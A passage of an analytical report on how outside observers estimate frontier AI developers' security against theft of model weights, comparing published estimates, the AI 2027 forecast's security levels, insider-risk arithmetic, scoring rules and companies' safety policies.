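By August 2025, several developers had said that their newest models might help people make biological weapons, and that their security helped make the models safe to release. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, from AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracks developers' safety practices, judged these claims company by company.

The author guessed that OpenAI was "slightly above SL2" and said that the company had disclosed nothing substantive about its security. In another post, the author thought the themes in OpenAI's written security standard sounded like "SL2 or slightly better", so the guess may be based largely on that document. The author found Google DeepMind's statement that it had implemented SL2 "totally credible", though DeepMind had not justified it. The author thought xAI's claim to be secure against motivated non-state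 attackers was very implausible, partly because even Google did not claim as much.

Anthropic said it was highly protected against most attackers, including organised criminal groups and corporate spies. Its standard excluded insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. AI Lab Watch objected that this exclusion probably covers many employees, and that an outsider who hacks one of them gets the same access. RAND's SL3 includes protection against insiders, so Anthropic's claim falls short of SL3 even if it is accurate, though it describes better protection against outsiders than SL2 requires. AI Lab Watch did not give Anthropic a RAND level.

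In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, published by AI Frontiers on 28 August 2025, the policy researchers Acharya and Delaney declined to rate any company, writing that it was "impossible to say exactly" which level each was at. The only evidence they offered was Google's statement, in the documentation for Gemini 2.5, that its security had been aligned with RAND's SL2.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz asked in his newsletter why Google would not be at SL2 or higher for every model worth deploying. One apparent insider, an unnamed commenter writing as someone at Google, replied "We totally are" and said that the next level up "requires some work". Anyone could have posted this, but it agrees with Google's public position, and the admission about the next level makes it slightly more believable.

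The table lists the estimates in the order in which they describe the companies.

| Who | Period described | Level | Companies covered | Support offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladish | February 2024 | Between SL2 and SL3, an "informed guess" | Most labs | Past work at Anthropic, talks with specialists, examples of hacks |
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | Barely stops amateurs (roughly SL1) | Leading US labs | Google DeepMind's framework, anecdotes |
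| Gladstone AI | June 2024 | None; practices that would worry professionals | Leading labs, with smaller ones "far lower" | Meetings with insiders |
| Belfield | September 2024 | Below SL3, stated as fact | All companies | None |
| Thiergart | May 2025 | Finishing SL2 and moving to SL3; some higher, some much lower | Most frontier labs | Probably her dealings with the labs |
| AI Lab Watch's author | August 2025 | OpenAI slightly above SL2; Google DeepMind's SL2 claim credible | Four named companies, two with a level | Company statements |

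### How independent the estimates are

Six sources mostly point to SL2 or SL3, but their agreement adds little confidence, partly because the scale leaves few other plausible answers. Anyone who had read RAND's report would have ruled out SL5 and doubted SL4, and few people would put a company worth billions of dollars at SL1. A reader who knew nothing else about the labs would therefore probably say "SL2 to SL3" as well. An estimate is more informative where it differs from that answer, as Thiergart's does at both ends.

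The people who made these estimates knew each other's work, and some knew each other. Ladish said that talking to the people who wrote the RAND report, especially Nevo and Lahav, had greatly influenced his thinking, though he stressed that he was not speaking for them. He also thanked Lahav by name. Lahav worked at the security company Pattern Labs, according to the report. In 2022 Ladish had written a forum post with Lennart Heim, whom RAND thanked for contributing to the 2024 report. Thiergart assumed that most of her audience had read the RAND report and AI 2027. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* credits Aschenbrenner with making its main claim earlier, and Aschenbrenner recommended RAND's report as the best public resource.

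These connections don't show that anyone copied a number. Ladish gave his estimate before the others on the list, and Thiergart's differs from his in its details. But if a few well-informed people in 2023 mistakenly believed that the labs were a bit above SL2, several later estimates could reflect that belief. The connections may also be why some of the estimates are good, because the people who know most about the labs' security tend to talk to each other.

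Gladstone's findings are the most clearly separate from the other estimates, because the firm collected its own accounts from insiders and did not use RAND's scale. Its description is also among the bleakest. But the published evidence consists of a few anecdotes, and people who agree to talk to investigators about their employer's security are probably more worried about it than their colleagues are.

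Only Ladish, Thiergart, Gladstone and Aschenbrenner had some form of inside contact with the labs. Ladish's experience inside a lab ended in 2022, and Aschenbrenner had not worked in security. Belfield and AI Lab Watch relied mostly on documents. Only two sources, Gladstone in 2024 and Thiergart in 2025, had fairly recent information from several labs, and only Thiergart gave a security level.

### Reasons to put the figure low or high

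Most people who published estimates wanted the labs to spend more on security or the government to step in. Ladish argued that companies would not reach SL5 without heavy government involvement. Aschenbrenner wanted the government to take responsibility for protecting the most advanced systems. Thiergart's task force exists because the labs are not at SL5, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that they probably won't get there before AI can automate AI research. Gladstone sells advice on AI risks to government agencies.

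This is a reason for caution, but it affects some estimates more than others. Ladish and Thiergart argue that the labs can't stop a major state, an argument that works equally well at SL2 or SL3, so neither had much to gain by understating the figure. Thiergart also needs the labs' cooperation and so has a reason not to embarrass them. Aschenbrenner's case depended more on the labs being negligent, and his estimate is the lowest.

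Developers have the opposite incentive. Customers and investors want to hear that a company is secure, and a low rating would be awkward for a developer whose safety case for a new model assumes that criminals can't steal it. Staff who have signed confidentiality agreements may also be free to reassure outsiders but not to describe weaknesses. However, a company that publishes a specific level has to defend it, which may be why Google claimed only SL2 while outsiders such as Aschenbrenner thought its security was perhaps the best in the industry. AI Lab Watch's author pointed out that a company can't simply demonstrate its level, even if it wants to. Without a trusted way to check, outsiders can't tell an honest claim of SL3 from an exaggerated one.

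## How the AI 2027 forecast reached its figure

Dean explained more of his reasoning than anyone else who published a security level in 2024 and 2025. He wrote his forecast in April 2025 to support AI 2027, a scenario about two fictional companies, OpenBrain and DeepCent, which represent the leading American and Chinese developers. The plot depends on when China steals an American model, so he needed a security level for each company at every stage up to December 2027. The projection starts from his rating of the real companies in December 2024, which he justifies in one short paragraph.

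### The 95 per cent test

Dean's test requires a company to have a 95 per cent chance of defeating a theft attempt lasting under two months. That is a higher probability than RAND's "likely thwart" requires, but the time limit makes the test easier because a company can pass by slowing a thief down.

The deadline hardly matters at level 2 because an OC2 operation lasts several weeks at most. WSL2 is therefore a somewhat stricter version of SL2. The two scales can differ on slow thefts only at level 3 and above.

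The 95 per cent figure also applies to a single attempt. If each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of success, at least one of 14 attempts is slightly more likely than not to succeed. A company could therefore meet the definition of WSL3 and still be unlikely to keep its weights for several years if many groups tried to steal them.

Dean added the deadline so that he could express security as a rate of data transfer. A thief with two months to take a one-terabyte file has to move half a terabyte a month, or about 1.5 megabits per second, which a home internet connection can handle. His appendix doesn't apply this consistently. It lists frontier weights in December 2024 as one terabyte in one table and two terabytes in another, but gives the same rate of half a terabyte a month for both. For December 2025 it pairs a four-terabyte file with a rate of one terabyte a month, so the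 theft would take four months instead of two. These numbers are clearly rough, but the WSL2 rating doesn't depend on them.

### Why weights and secrets get separate levels

Dean added a second scale for algorithmic secrets, meaning research insights and code. To reach a given "secrets security level" (SSL), a company must have a 95 per cent chance of losing at most 1 kilobyte of the most important 10 kilobytes of information from the past month. A kilobyte of plain text is about 170 words.

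The two kinds of theft involve very different amounts of data. Dean compared 1 kilobyte a month with 2 terabytes a month and called the difference around a million times. It is actually about two billion, which strengthens his point. A company might notice terabytes leaving a data centre, or cap the connections that would carry them, but neither measure would stop a paragraph of text. Dean also thought that around 1,000 employees had fairly broad access to the insights and could probably reproduce them from memory, including after moving to a competitor. He thought a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to get something important.

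He put the leading US company's protection of its algorithmic secrets at SSL1 in December 2024, one level below its protection of its weights. RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights also treated them separately from weights, because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise. AI 2027's level 2 figure for the companies therefore applies only to their weights.

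### From 1,000 staff to level 2

Dean based his estimate mainly on the threat from insiders. OC3 includes insiders, so a company can't be at WSL3 unless it can stop them. He described OpenAI and Anthropic as start-ups whose security efforts were noteworthy but at an early stage. He assumed that around 1,000 of their employees could interact with model weights in their daily research, and that key parts of their security probably relied on technology such as Nvidia's confidential computing. He concluded that weak protection against insiders still kept them at WSL2.

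He labelled the figure of 1,000 an assumption and gave no source for it. He used the same number for employees with broad access to algorithmic insights and for the size of the leading US company's team. The figure looks more like a guess that nearly everyone in research could read the weights than an estimate of how many could. That was plausible in 2024, when RAND found that many existing workflows gave researchers full access. But a company could have had 1,000 researchers who ran experiments on a model through an internal service and far fewer who could copy the file, a difference that matters a great deal for theft.

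The remark about confidential computing is also a guess, and Dean did not explain why it counts against the companies. RAND's benchmark doesn't require confidential computing until SL4, so a company that really relied on it would already be doing something the lower levels don't require. He may have meant that it protects weights from someone who has broken into the machine but not from an employee with permission to read them.

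More importantly, the argument only gives an upper limit. It explains why OpenAI and Anthropic were below WSL3, but it doesn't show that they had reached WSL2, which would take a 95 per cent chance of stopping a capable professional hacker. Dean seems to have assumed that they had. He may well have been right, but Aschenbrenner, who thought the labs could barely stop amateurs, would have disagreed.

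The rating for Google has even less support. Dean wrote that more established technology companies like Google "might be at WSL3", but he gave no estimate of how many Google staff could reach the weights and no reason to think that Google handled insiders better. A company with a long-established security department probably does stop more outside attacks, but the obstacle he had identified for the other companies was insiders.

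### The insider arithmetic

Dean also estimated how many employees were already compromised, meaning that they were actively leaking sensitive information to the rival country, either as spies or under coercion. He did not use this estimate to derive WSL2. He assumed a rate of about 0.5 per cent for US staff in 2024, which he called roughly consistent with the rate of spies among the 1,000 most important employees of the Manhattan Project.

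If each person has the same independent chance *p* of being compromised, the chance that none of *n* people is compromised is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 1,000 people at 0.5 per cent, this is 0.995^1000, or about 0.7 per cent, so the company almost certainly has at least one compromised employee and should expect about five. For 30 people, the chance that none is compromised is 0.995^30, or about 86 per cent.

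The result is sensitive to the rate. The table gives the chance that nobody is compromised for rates of 0.5 per cent, 1 per cent (the peak Dean expected in 2026) and 0.1 per cent (a more optimistic assumption).

| People with access | Rate 0.1% | Rate 0.5% | Rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 30 | 97% | 86% | 74% |
| 100 | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 200 | 82% | 37% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |

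At the 0.5 per cent rate, there is a 14 per cent chance that at least one of 30 people with access is compromised. WSL3 allows an attacker a 5 per cent chance of success, so if a compromised insider could always get the weights out, a company would have to limit access to about ten people. Few companies could work like that, so reaching WSL3 must also involve making theft hard for someone who already has access.

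This example applies Dean's 0.5 per cent rate to weights, but he gave it for people with access to recent algorithmic secrets. An employee who would describe a research idea to a foreign contact may not be willing to copy terabytes of company data, which is much easier to detect, so the rate for weights is probably lower.

The 0.5 per cent rate also covers the wrong attackers for a WSL3 rating. It counts people who leak to a rival state, and state intelligence agencies belong to OC4 and OC5. It leaves out an angry employee acting alone, who belongs to OC3. Dean wrote that stronger classes of attacker compromise insiders at higher rates, but he gave no separate figure for each class. The calculation is therefore better evidence about whether a company could keep China out than about whether it had reached WSL3.

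The calculation also assumes that employees are compromised independently of one another, which probably makes the result look too certain. A recruiter may bring in people who know each other, and an intelligence service that already has one good source may not look for another. If compromised employees always came in pairs, the chance that a company of 1,000 had none would rise from 0.7 per cent to about 8 per cent. That is still low, so the independence assumption matters less than the rate of compromise.

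The Manhattan Project comparison is hard to assess because Dean did not list the cases he counted. Such a count can include only spies who were eventually discovered, so the true rate was at least as high. But a wartime weapons project was a more obvious target than an AI company in 2024. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #190* (October 2026) that an OpenAI employee was caught planting a bug, but a single case can't establish the rate.

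### What the workshop participants answered

Dean partly based his forecasts on anonymous polls of security professionals at two events. The first was a workshop at FAR.Labs in Berkeley on 16 November 2024, where 27 of 30 participants answered. The second was an online session on 23 January 2025 with 10 participants. He reported a 90 per cent response rate for this session too, which would mean nine answers, although his footnotes refer to the views of 10 people.

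| Statement or question | Result |
|---|---|
| **November 2024 (27 answers)** | |
| A state will most likely steal frontier weights from a US company before 2030 | 21 agreed, 4 neutral, 2 disagreed |
| No AI company will achieve SL5 for its weights without legal pressure and US government help | 17 agreed, 5 neutral, 5 disagreed |
| With top defence priority and over $100 billion, the government could bring a frontier developer to SL5 in under six months | 6 agreed, 6 neutral, 15 disagreed |
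| **January 2025 (about 10 answers)** | |
| Chance that 200 top researchers in a US government project include a foreign spy or coerced person | 51% |
| The same for a Chinese government project | 32% |
| Chance that the US government would learn within a month that a state had stolen frontier weights in 2027 | 47% |
| Chance that the Stargate data centre, or one of similar size, meets SL5 before 2028 | 42% |

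None of the published poll questions is about any company's security level at the time, so the polls don't directly support the WSL2 rating. Dean took the first result as a sign that current security was far from enough to stop a state. That is a fair reading, but it would be equally true of a company at SL2 or SL3, and the question covered thefts until 2030.

The 27 respondents weren't a random sample of a larger group of specialists. If they had been, the first result would suggest that between about 59 and 89 per cent of that group agreed. But they had chosen to attend a workshop on AI security, and people who think theft is likely have more reason to go. Some may also have heard the same talks or discussed the same scenarios beforehand. Anonymity does make it easier to give a gloomy answer about an employer or client. The poll is good evidence that pessimism about state theft was common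 among people working on the problem, but weak evidence about how secure the companies were.

One January result gives a rough check on the insider rate. Respondents put the chance of at least one compromised person among 200 at 51 per cent, which implies a rate of about 0.36 per cent per person, assuming independence. This is a little below Dean's 0.5 per cent, as expected, because respondents had to imagine a group selected to keep spies out. But the check relies on the opinions of about ten people, not on known cases.

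Dean also adjusted some of the answers to fit the scenario. Participants gave the government a 47 per cent chance of discovering a theft within a month, but he had it do so in the scenario because he expected the government to pay closer attention as AI advanced. He had the leading US project reach WSL5 by the end of 2027, though participants put the chance of SL5 at a large data centre by then at 42 per cent. These choices are reasonable for a single scenario in which AI may progress faster than participants had in mind, but they don't represent what participants thought most likely.

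### The predictions and their grading

Dean gave both whole-number levels and decimal ones. The whole numbers are the decimals rounded down.

| Date | OpenBrain, weights | OpenBrain, secrets | DeepCent, weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2 (2.2) | 1 (1.5) | 0 (0.5) |
| December 2025 | 2 (2.7) | 2 (2.0) | 1 (1.2) |
| December 2026 | 3 (3.3) | 2 (2.4) | 3 (3.4) |
| April 2027 | 3 (3.8) | 3 (3.3) | 4 (4.2) |
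| August 2027 | 4 (4.3) | 3 (3.9) | 4 (4.6) |
| December 2027 | 5 (5.0) | 5 (5.0) | 5 (5.0) |

The AI 2027 forecast predicted that American companies would stay at WSL2 through 2025 because they lacked an incentive to improve. The Chinese company DeepSeek had brought freely available models closer to the best American ones, so a stolen model was worth less, and companies gained more from letting many employees work with the weights than from tighter security. The forecast expected models to begin speeding up AI research noticeably in 2026. A lead over China would then compound, giving the companies a reason to protect it.

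Dean described the main challenge of WSL3 as restricting the high-bandwidth connections out of data centres. This fits awkwardly with his explanation for WSL2, which was about insiders. His figures have the number of staff with access to key secrets doubling to 2,000 by December 2026, and the number of compromised staff rising from 5 to 20. Bandwidth limits would stop an insider from sending the weights out over the network, but not from carrying them out on a few disks. The limits also become less useful if developers switch to smaller models. Dean expected frontier weights to peak at 10 terabytes in April 2027 and halve by that December. He had the required transfer rate fall with them, so the limits would need to get tighter.

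The boldest prediction is the move from WSL3 to WSL5 in about 12 months, when RAND had suggested about five years for defences of that kind. Dean argues for the shorter time on the grounds that the government would make security a top priority after a Chinese theft, and that superhuman AI would do much of the security work. Someone who doubts that AI will advance that quickly has no reason to accept the WSL5 date, but can still accept the 2024 rating, which doesn't depend on anything that happens in 2027.

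After publication, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that the forecast has DeepCent reach WSL3 in late 2026, but in the scenario China tightens its weight security only after moving researchers to an isolated site in early 2027. The forecast now states in a footnote that the later date is more consistent, but it keeps its original figures because the gap is small.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a February 2026 review by the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind AI 2027, estimated that quantitative measures of AI progress had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Its written discussion covers revenue, computing power and coding ability, but not security levels.

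In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised the overall pace to roughly 70 to 90 per cent and did comment on security. They noted that the scenario has OpenBrain at SL3 by mid-2026, which matches Dean's decimals if one interpolates linearly between December 2025 and December 2026, since they cross 3.0 at about that time. They judged that Anthropic and OpenAI had not earned the SL3 label because neither was yet secure against current AI agents, though they found it unclear how such agents fit into the scale. They added that the companies' security might look better for weights alone.

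That last remark matters because Dean's prediction was about weights alone. He defines OC3 as people with budgets and insider access, which does not include an AI agent running on a developer's own machines. The companies could therefore fail the test that Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead applied and still have reached WSL3 on time. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* does not settle whether they had, since its comment on weights is a single hedged sentence with no evidence about either company. AI Futures Project had posted no later grading by early October 2026, more than two months before the forecast's December date for WSL3.

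## How a list of safeguards becomes a level

Dean derived a security level from one assumption, that about 1,000 employees could interact with the weights. Most people who rate a developer usually start instead with a partial list of the safeguards it seems to have. They need a rule for turning that list into a level, and nobody who published an estimate in 2024 or 2025 spelled one out. Different reasonable rules can give the same developer ratings two levels apart.

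### Three rules applied to one developer

The overview tables in RAND's 2024 report list 26 measures for SL1, 40 more for SL2 and another 40 for SL3. A hypothetical developer might have all 26 SL1 measures, 38 of the SL2 measures (95 per cent), 24 of the SL3 measures (60 per cent) and none from SL4.

| Rule | How it works | Score | Score if the rater learns of a stray copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every control in place | Highest level at which the developer has all the measures for that level and the levels below | SL1 | Below SL1 |
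| Most controls in place | Highest level at which it has more than half the measures for that level and for each level below | SL3 | SL3 |
| Nearest fit | Add up the shares: 1 + 0.95 + 0.60 | 2.55, between SL2 and SL3 | About 2.4 |

RAND's cumulative benchmarks use the strictest rule. Even if the two missing SL2 measures were shredding printouts and disabling guest accounts, the developer would score the same as a start-up that bought a sensible cloud service and did little else. The rule can also penalise a company for following RAND's advice. RAND generally recommends getting one level's controls working well before paying for the next, but it tells companies that need to climb several levels within a few years to start early on the measures that take longest. Such a company would have SL3 measures running while it still had gaps at SL2.

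The majority rule has the opposite problem, because it ignores which measures are missing. The cut-off is also arbitrary. If a rater requires two-thirds of the measures instead of half, the developer drops from SL3 to SL2.

The nearest-fit score of 2.55 looks more precise than it is. It gives equal weight to all 40 measures at a level and treats every step between levels as the same size, although the attackers' budgets rise far more at some steps than at others. Dean also gives decimals for OpenBrain and DeepCent, but he did not say he got them by counting measures.

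Now suppose a researcher once copied the weights to a test server on the company network and forgot about them. The server has no login and no logs. A rater who knows only about the main weight store will give the same three scores as before. But a thief who takes over any employee's laptop can now copy the whole model, and a lone professional with a few weeks could plausibly do that. If the server also faces the internet, an amateur might manage it. So SL3 and 2.55 both overstate what the company can stop, and even SL1 may be too generous.

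If the rater learns about the copy, the developer fails at least two more SL1 measures (access control and access logs) and three more SL2 measures (hardware-key login, logging of sensitive interactions and monitoring of copies). Counting just those five, the nearest-fit score drops to about 2.4. Only the strict score falls by a whole level. That is a weak argument for the strict rule, since its score would fall just as far if staff had left their screens unlocked.

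None of the rules works here because a thief needs only one route. RAND points out that different kinds of attack can be independent paths to the weights, and that extra spending on one kind doesn't make up for a gap in another. Suppose there are ten independent routes, nine with a 1 per cent chance of success and one with an 80 per cent chance. The average is about 9 per cent, but a thief who tries all ten has about an 82 per cent chance of success (1 − 0.99^9 × 0.2). Closing the nine 1 per cent routes would only reduce this to 80 per cent.

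The thief also has to find the forgotten server, and the copy on it may be old. A stray copy is therefore somewhat less serious than calculated, but probably not by much on a network where an intruder can search for large files.

### How insiders settle the boundary between SL2 and SL3

Ladish's guess that most labs were between SL2 and SL3 is compatible with Belfield's flat statement that no companies were meeting SL3, because a lab between the two levels hasn't reached SL3. Both descriptions are true of the invented developer, Ladish's under the nearest-fit rule and Belfield's under the strict one.

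The two claims differ mainly in how low a security level they allow. Belfield's would also be true of a company at SL1, while Ladish's implies that most labs had at least roughly reached SL2. Google's statement that its security was aligned with SL2 is compatible with both if "aligned" allows for a few gaps.

Whether a developer belongs above or below the SL3 line usually depends on its defences against insiders, which RAND's benchmarks cover only from SL3 up. By a rough count, ten of the 40 SL3 measures deal mainly with people who already have access. They include the copy-resistant interface, extra approval for sensitive actions, monitoring of those actions and the insider threat programme. The invented developer's 24 SL3 measures could include all ten or none of them, and its score would still be 2.55. It has a reasonable chance of stopping an angry researcher if it has all ten, but probably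 has to rely on the researcher's loyalty if it has none.

RAND says these measures also reduce the risk from outside attackers who masquerade as employees or take over their devices. Without them, a developer with strong outer defences may still lose its weights to a criminal group that gets hold of the right person's account. But a developer with poor outer defences is below SL3 however well it watches its staff.

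Anthropic's policy from May 2025 shows how much can depend on insiders. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, quotes a passage that lists "internal employees", organised cybercrime and corporate spies among the groups Anthropic meant to protect its weights from. But the standard excluded insiders who had access or could request it, so it covered only employees in much the same position as an outsider who has broken into an ordinary laptop. Someone who read only the quoted passage could easily conclude that Anthropic was claiming SL3.

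According to AI Lab Watch, Anthropic added this exclusion at the last minute, presumably because it had to meet the standard and couldn't under the old wording. If so, insider protection was the part of SL3 that Anthropic lacked in 2025, but it may have had other reasons for the change.

### Promises, recommendations and claims in safety policies

Frontier safety policies, which set out what a company will do as its models become more dangerous, are the main public evidence about developers' security. In December 2025, METR found 12 such policies, and all but the one from the Korean company Naver covered the security of model weights. The table shows what some of them said about protecting weights. Anthropic has since replaced the version shown.

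| Developer | Protection described | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | Against most attackers, including organised crime, but not insiders with access | Standard that Anthropic says it has met |
| OpenAI | Six groups of practices, such as access management and auditing; no attackers named | Requirement for models with "High" capability |
| Google DeepMind | RAND SL2 for three capability thresholds, SL3 for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, SL4 for AI that automates it | Recommendation |
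| Microsoft | Against most cybercrime groups and insider threats | Requirement for high-risk models |
| Meta | Access for a core research team only, or for a few experts at the highest risk level | Requirement for high-risk models |
| Magic | Extremely difficult for non-state actors, and eventually states, to steal weights | Promise that applies once models show dangerous capabilities |
| Amazon | Named encryption standards and hardware login tokens; no attackers named in the summary | Description of current practice |
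| xAI | Against "a motivated non-state actor" | Claim about the present, without details |

Microsoft's wording is very close to RAND's definition of SL3, but it describes what Microsoft will do for models it rates as high-risk, so it is not evidence that Microsoft has SL3 security today. A rater who ticks off SL3 measures because a policy mentions them is counting promised controls as existing ones. The security statements from Amazon and xAI describe the present, as does Anthropic's claim to have met its own standard.

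OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (in version 2.2) also reserved the right to adopt weaker safeguards than planned if competitors did not adopt comparable ones. OpenAI set conditions on doing so, including that it would publicly acknowledge the change and stay more protective than the competitor. AI Lab Watch expected companies not to follow their plans anyway, because strong security is expensive and slows down development.

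AI Lab Watch nevertheless used the policies to estimate the companies' goals, and found that the companies planned only SL3 or SL4 for powerful AI. This is probably the best use of such documents. If a company plans SL3 for some future model, it most likely doesn't have SL3 yet, although it could be ahead of schedule. A plan can therefore support a rough upper limit on current security, but gives almost no support for a lower one.

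Two of the most important policies have changed since these comparisons. Anthropic moved to a new version of its policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, consists mainly of recommendations for the whole industry, a Frontier Safety Roadmap and a series of Risk Reports. The safety levels that used to determine Anthropic's security measures are now covered in an appendix of notes. In the Roadmap, Anthropic says it will need to "quickly and dramatically improve" its preparedness in several areas, and it lists preventing the theft, sabotage or manipulation of its models first. This refers to what future models will require, so a rater can't infer the company's current level from it.

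Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it had met two of the Roadmap's goals by launching a set of ambitious research projects and finishing an internal report on its data retention policies. Both may be useful, but neither is a safeguard that a thief would have to get past. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. For someone trying to rate Anthropic's security, honest goals are less misleading than unkept promises, but they are harder to match to RAND's list.

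OpenAI's 2025 policy defined security controls for models with "High" capability and left the standard for "Critical" models to a later update, which the company expected to make before any model reached that level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its Astra model had critical cyber capabilities. Less than two weeks later, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company was rewriting its safety rules and tightening network access and permissions across its research systems. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written around its legal obligations, also has a chapter on security risk management. A rater therefore has to check which document was in force on the date of the rating and whether the company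 had put the changes into practice by then.

### System cards, certificates and legal duties

A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a new model, covering its test results and safeguards. It is more useful than a policy for dating a claim because it describes the company's position at a particular release. Google's SL2 statement came from this kind of documentation. But the cards vary a lot in depth, even between models from the same company, and xAI released Grok 4 without one, although it had committed to sharing its evaluation results.

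Certificates have a different advantage, since an outside auditor has checked something, but it can be hard to work out what. Amazon says its key management service has a certificate under FIPS 140-2, a US standard for encryption equipment. The certificate is good evidence that a thief would have trouble extracting the keys from the equipment, but it doesn't show how many employees can use those keys to read the weights.

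RAND's benchmarks include some outside standards. SL3 requires the measures in NIST SP 800-171, a US government standard for contractors that handle sensitive information, or an equivalent. SL4 requires compliance with FedRAMP High, the strictest of the usual security baselines for cloud services sold to US federal agencies. A company with FedRAMP High approval for a government product has met one SL4 measure for that product. The approval may not cover its research servers, where stray copies of the weights are most likely.

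California's SB 53 may lead to better documents, because it requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by "internal or external parties". A developer that says nothing about insiders would be omitting part of what is required. Fines can reach $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The risk of a fine gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to word them vaguely.

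### Grading the documents

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the 12 policies for SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. They scored each policy from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Vague wording such as "may consider" scored lower than a firm commitment. Two researchers each scored some of the criteria, and two more checked the results for consistency.

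Scores for security measures varied more than scores for any other kind of safeguard. Amazon scored highest, at 74 per cent, because it gave nearly three pages of specifics. Microsoft scored 49 per cent, Anthropic and OpenAI 40, Meta 10, and xAI and Naver zero. xAI makes one of the strongest claims in the table above, that a motivated non-state attacker could not steal its critical model information, but it doesn't describe any measures that would stop such an attacker.

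These scores measure how specific a policy is, so they shouldn't be read as security levels. A company with excellent security and a two-page policy would score badly. Stelling and colleagues make this point themselves, and add that a company could score well and then not follow its policy. Detail can also raise new questions, as in Amazon's policy, which states that any "local, temporary copies" of model data for experiments are encrypted. This practice would break RAND's SL2 rule that weights stay on servers if "local" means on researchers' own computers and the data include frontier weights, but not if it means storage attached to a server.

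A separate criterion covered whether each policy specified how much security a given capability requires. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, scored highest at 90 per cent, while OpenAI scored 10 per cent. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its policy.

In the result most relevant to rating developers, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies on their evidence that the measures they describe are enough to reach the security they say they need. Amazon scored highest, at 50 per cent, for using formal methods (mathematical checks that a system behaves as specified) on some measures. Eight companies scored 10 per cent or less. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described any substantial outside verification, and both scored 25 per cent. So even a reader who believes everything in the policies has little basis for judging which attackers the listed measures would stop.

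### What outsiders cannot see

The facts that would settle most disagreements about a developer's level are not public. The most important is who can access the weights, including how many people can copy them and how many can only query the model. This largely determines whether the developer has the insider protection that SL3 requires.

It would also help a great deal to have results from red teams, the groups a company pays to attack it, including what the team tried, how much time it had and whether it got to the weights. A company that says only that it conducts such tests has met an item on RAND's list, even if it failed every test.

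Detection time, meaning how long the company takes to notice an intruder, is just as revealing. A thief sending out a one-terabyte file at 100 megabits per second needs about 22 hours. If the security team notices and cuts the connection within an hour, the thief gets 45 gigabytes, less than 5 per cent of the file. If the team takes a week, the thief gets the whole model. Two companies with identical monitoring tools could differ this much because one has more people reading the alerts.

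Companies have a good reason to keep some of this secret. Attackers could use a list of missing safeguards to choose a route, and a published detection time to judge how fast they need to work. But secrecy also protects a company from embarrassment, and detailed commitments can create legal liability, as Stelling and colleagues note. An outsider can't tell which of these reasons explains a particular omission.

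AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* suggests that a company could, at little risk, say that competent testers tried a certain attack and failed, or name the attackers it does not expect to stop. It could also report past security incidents, which OpenAI had declined to do. A statement about a failed attack reveals little to a thief who would have tried it anyway. Such a statement would be weaker evidence than a full test report, because the company would choose which attacks to mention, but much better than a list of practices.

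Outside review is another option. Anthropic's current policy covers selecting external reviewers, giving them access and publishing reports with redactions. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, set up to help oversee the company, has been able to request a review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers. A reviewer who has seen the redacted material could report a conclusion about weight security without publishing the details. The value of that conclusion for rating the company would depend on whether the reviewer tested the safeguards or only read about them.

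### Whether a single number is worth having

The case against a single number is fairly strong. A single number hides the weakest route, which matters most to a thief. It gives the same score to a developer that can stop its own researchers from taking the weights and one that can't. It also encourages companies to work through the list instead of looking for their own weak points, a risk that RAND acknowledges with any very prescriptive framework. General security frameworks, such as the widely used NIST Cybersecurity Framework, have moved away from predefined levels for related reasons, and leave each organisation to define its own requirements.

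RAND replies that this freedom works well when a company mostly risks its own money. When a theft could harm the public, everyone shares the risk of one security team's unusual idea of what is adequate. Without shared levels, organisations can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what they need. Policymakers also have to tie security requirements to a model's capabilities, which is hard without a scale. Several standards for narrower types of system do use levels, including the one for encryption equipment.

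Developers' policies use the same level number for different degrees of protection. In G42's policy, "security level 2" means that even a state-sponsored organisation would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. Google DeepMind's policy follows RAND, so its security level 2 is meant to stop lone professionals and low-priority attacks. A legislator who treated the two as equivalent would be badly misled. A common scale would solve this, and RAND's is the only one that several developers and most outside estimators already refer to.

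Both sides are right about different uses of the number. A level works well as a requirement, because an inspector with access can check each safeguard and test whether the whole system holds. It works much less well as an outsider's measurement, because "2.5" could describe almost any mixture of strengths and weaknesses. A rater can keep the common scale and avoid most of the problem by giving separate levels for outside attackers, insiders and each place where the company keeps a full copy of the weights. If the invented developer lacked the ten insider measures, its rating might be "between SL2 and SL3 against outsiders, below SL3 against its own researchers, unknown for the research servers". From that one line, a policymaker could see that the first thing to ask for is a search of the research servers.

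## What security incidents show about the estimates

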